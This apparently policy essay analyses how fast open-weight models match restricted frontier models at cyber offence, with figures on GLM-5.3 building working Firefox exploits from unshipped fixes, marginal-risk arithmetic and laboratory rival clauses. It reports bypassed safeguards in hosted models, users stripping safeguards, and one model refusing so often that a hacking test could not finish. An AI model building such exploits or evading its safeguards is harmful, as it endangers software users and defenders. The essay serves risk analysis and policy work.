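The formula works only if the next lag resembles earlier ones. AISI warned in its summer study that its 4-to-7-month figure did not predict whether open-weight models would match the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which were among the largest it had seen. Such jumps can take longer to copy because followers may first have to work out a new training method. GLM-5.3 matched one important part of the recent jump within the usual time, but one success isn't enough to show that the formula is reliable.

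Developers and governments can also change the lag. According to Ding and Anderson, Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model, and Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model. In October, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed an export ban on AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. Its draft could also restrict the overseas use of "world-leading" language models. If the ministry adopts and enforces these rules, the next dangerous ability could take much longer than ten months to reach a downloadable model. But a developer in another country could still publish a model with that ability, and further training might restore some of the abilities that Tencent and Moonshot scaled down.

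A general index also averages many skills, whereas an attacker may need only one. GLM-5.2, for example, came close to Mythos Preview at finding flaws while it was still well behind overall. But on Anthropic's internal test of taking control of programs, GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 both failed all 100 tasks, while GLM-5.3 completed 4%, according to Kumari. That is a low score, but an attacker who can try many times may need only one success. An average lag would be a poor guide to when a score like this first rises above zero.

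An open-weight model may be dangerous without matching the closed one. Mediafax, citing WIRED, reports that the evaluation company Vals tested models on two simulated company networks. OpenAI's restricted GPT-6 Sol Daybreak achieved about 81% of the objectives, and an open-weight DeepSeek model achieved 73%. The gap was wider in the harder scenario, where OpenAI's model achieved 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's achieved 21. But one attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's model, so the price of one OpenAI attempt would buy at least five DeepSeek attempts. Better software around the weaker model could narrow the gap further.

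### What GLM-5.3 did with unshipped security fixes

Epoch AI tested whether an open-weight model could build attacks from security fixes that a software project had published but not yet delivered to users. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that the model, GLM-5.3, produced working attacks on all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing.

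The whole Firefox project cost more than $100,000, including preparation and early tests. Spread over six versions, that is at least $17,000 each, which is a better estimate of what a newcomer would pay for the first few attacks. The $1,000 figure is more relevant to a group that has already done the preparation. Epoch also spent around $100,000 on similar attempts on Google Chrome, but they failed.

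The result matters because GLM-5.3 scored 5 points below Mythos Preview on Epoch's cybersecurity index, so someone waiting for an open-weight model to match Mythos Preview on that index would have concluded in October that defenders still had time. The result also shows that a fix can help attackers before it helps users. Ament and colleagues therefore want projects to keep fixes private until they are ready to deliver them. They think the weekly updates that Firefox and Chrome now send out may not be fast enough.

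### Capability and actual harm

An open-weight model can match a dangerous closed model without causing a disaster. Lambert argued in early autumn that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview had been open-weight in April. When he wrote, GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month, and he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He expected more security incidents, but thought they would look like a faster version of an existing problem.

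A wave of disclosures of critical software flaws followed, which people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his argument but admits that he is nervous about it and that "fine" may be the wrong word. He now expects an expensive change in how the industry maintains software. He also points out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. An attacker using the Firefox flaws, for example, would still need victims to visit a website.

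More disclosures can mean that attackers have more to work with, or that defenders are finding and fixing old flaws. Reports of attacks are better evidence of harm. Ding and Anderson cite the security firm CrowdStrike, which said in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. That shows misuse, but it doesn't show how many of the attacks would have failed without the model.

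No collapse happened in the first two months after GLM-5.3's release, so Lambert's argument is strongest against predictions of an immediate one. It is a weaker guide to the next model. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers or defenders more overall, and two months is too short to settle that question.

### The case for marginal risk

Developers often argue that releasing a model adds little danger when similar models are already public. The relevant quantity is marginal risk, the risk with the release minus the risk without it.

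This argument is sound when the models are similar. Suppose attackers can use a downloadable model to do something harmful, and a second developer has a model with the same ability and safeguards. If the second developer keeps its model private, attackers will use the downloadable one, and the public will lose a useful product while gaining almost no safety. Anthropic made a version of this argument about the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June, when it found that the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could reproduce the demonstration that had worried the government.

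The lag gives a rough way to put a number on the argument. If free access to an ability adds *r* to the risk each month, and another open-weight model would provide it L months later anyway, then publishing early adds about

*r* × L.

If the risk is 0.1 percentage points a month and the lag is five months, an early release adds 0.5 points. If an equivalent model is already public, the lag L and the marginal risk are both zero. By the ExploitBench standard, restricting Mythos Preview prevented nearly five months of open access, so the benefit was whatever harm that access would have caused.

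But an open model should count as "similar" only if it performs similarly at the dangerous task. Baptista and Chen report Z.ai's comparison of its GLM-5.3 with Mythos 5, Anthropic's restricted model from June. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% at finding and confirming known flaws, and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. But in a six-hour test of building attacks, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247. A company that looked only at the first test could conclude that publishing a model like Mythos 5 would add no danger. Nobody has independently verified these figures, but Z.ai had little reason to exaggerate its model's weakness at building attacks.

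The comparison also has to include how much a release helps other developers catch up. A company that releases a model on the grounds that a rival will soon release a similar one may be helping the rival do so.

### How small steps add up

Each release changes the baseline for judging the next one. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the yearly risk of a very serious cyberattack is 1%, and every developer follows a rule that its release may add no more than 0.5 percentage points.

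| Release | Risk before | Risk after | Added to the previous level | Added to the original 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0% | 1.4% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Second | 1.4% | 1.8% | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Third | 1.8% | 2.2% | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Fourth | 2.2% | 2.6% | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Fifth | 2.6% | 3.0% | 0.4 | 2.0 |

The risk triples to 3% even though every developer follows the rule. If a model is released every two months, this takes less than a year. Each developer has to justify only the 0.4 percentage points it adds, so nobody decides that a 3% risk is acceptable.

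Anthropic's tests of whether its models help with biology are a real example of such steps. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi describes an exercise where graders estimated how long it would take to reproduce teams' work without the model. The estimate was 15 working days for Mythos 5.2 and 8.4 for Opus 5.5, which had come out less than two months earlier. He calls the overall results a modest improvement and agrees with Anthropic that the model did not cross its next danger threshold. But he writes that "the frog continues to boil" and wants Anthropic to say what higher number would have crossed the threshold. Without a number set in advance, models could go through a long series of modest improvements without ever being judged to have crossed it.

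Developers or regulators could catch the accumulation by choosing a reference date and comparing every later release with a fixed baseline, the world as it was on that date. If the limit in the table were 1 point above the original level, the third release would exceed it, even though it added no more than the first.

There are good objections to this proposal. Once a dangerous model can be downloaded, stopping an identical one achieves little, however high the total risk has become. A fixed baseline would also let the first two developers use up 0.8 of the permitted percentage point, leaving later developers less room because of risks they didn't create. The real baseline can also fall. If defenders fix enough software between releases to cut the risk by 0.4 percentage points each time, it returns to 1% before every new release and the increases don't accumulate.

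The last reply depends on evidence that defences are improving that fast. The marginal-risk calculation doesn't provide it, so somebody has to measure total risk from time to time. It seems best to use marginal risk to decide whether blocking a particular model would do any good, and a fixed baseline to decide when governments or the industry must act on total risk. A single developer can't enforce that baseline, since its rivals also add to the risk.

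Holding back a model does the most good when it is the first with a dangerous ability. No equivalent is public yet, so measuring its risk against a fixed baseline should give much the same result as an honest calculation of its marginal risk.

### What laboratories' rules say about rivals

Some laboratories have written the marginal-risk argument into their safety rules. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework let the company lower its safeguards if another developer released a highly capable model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI first had to confirm that this had happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also had to announce the change publicly and keep its protections stronger than the other developer's. The company began revising the framework in August 2026, so these conditions may change.

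Versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy from 2025 contained a similar exception. They let Anthropic consider weaker safeguards if a rival crossed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, because Anthropic would then add little to the risk. In return, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

OpenAI's conditions make it harder to use a rival as an excuse, and the public announcement would at least let outsiders object. But they don't fully prevent standards from falling across the industry in small steps, because a company can lower its own standards and still be slightly safer than its least careful rival. The main protection is the judgement about overall risk, which the company makes itself.

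GLM-5.3 resembles the kind of release these clauses were written for, since it was strong at hacking and users could remove its safeguards. OpenAI still announced stricter protections for Astra a few days after GLM-5.3's weights came out. But Astra was considerably more capable than GLM-5.3, so this isn't a clear test of the clause.

Open-weight developers are the rivals most likely to trigger such a clause, and they often face fewer checks. Özcan and colleagues observed in 2025 that one company could freely publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that another considered too dangerous to release with open weights. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, a voluntary White House framework now reviews certain closed models for cyber risk but reportedly doesn't cover open-source ones.

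### Open weights in attack and defence

Defenders have good reasons to want open-weight models. AISI notes that users can adapt them to a particular job and run them without sending data to the developer. That privacy matters to a security team because its files may describe weaknesses it hasn't fixed yet. Some safety research, including some of AISI's own, also needs access to weights. Low prices also make it cheaper for companies to test their own networks, as the chief executive of Vals points out.

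Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can then stop millions. Henry Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI calls this overstated. According to The Next Web, he thinks attackers adapt faster, since a criminal gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. He is probably right about hospitals, but large technology companies can often update much faster than hospitals, so whether attackers or defenders have the advantage likely depends on the target.

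The main complaint about open-weight developers is that some publish little evidence of safety testing. In December 2025, Transformer found no mention of tests for dangerous abilities in DeepSeek's documentation for V3.2. DeepSeek may have run tests and kept the results private, and the model was probably too weak to be very dangerous. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, and SaferAI found that the model refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks it was given. By contrast, Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test.

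Closed models have weaknesses too. The Next Web reports that the research organisation FAR.AI found hundreds of general-purpose ways around the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But xAI and Google can fix a weakness for every customer of their hosted services at once.

Transformer worried that careless releases would encourage others to cut corners, asking "If dangerous models are going to exist in the world, why not release another?" But some Chinese developers became more careful during 2026. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model. When Z.ai announced the model, it also listed 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, according to eWeek.

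Özcan and colleagues go further, proposing several levels of access, with open weights only for models whose developers have shown that the risks are manageable. A developer could first give access to vetted defenders, then offer a hosted service, and publish the weights last. Z.ai's two-week wait lengthened the time between Mythos Preview and a downloadable rival from 129 days to 143. A two-month wait would have lengthened it to about 190 days, though Z.ai would have risked losing users to any competitor that published sooner.
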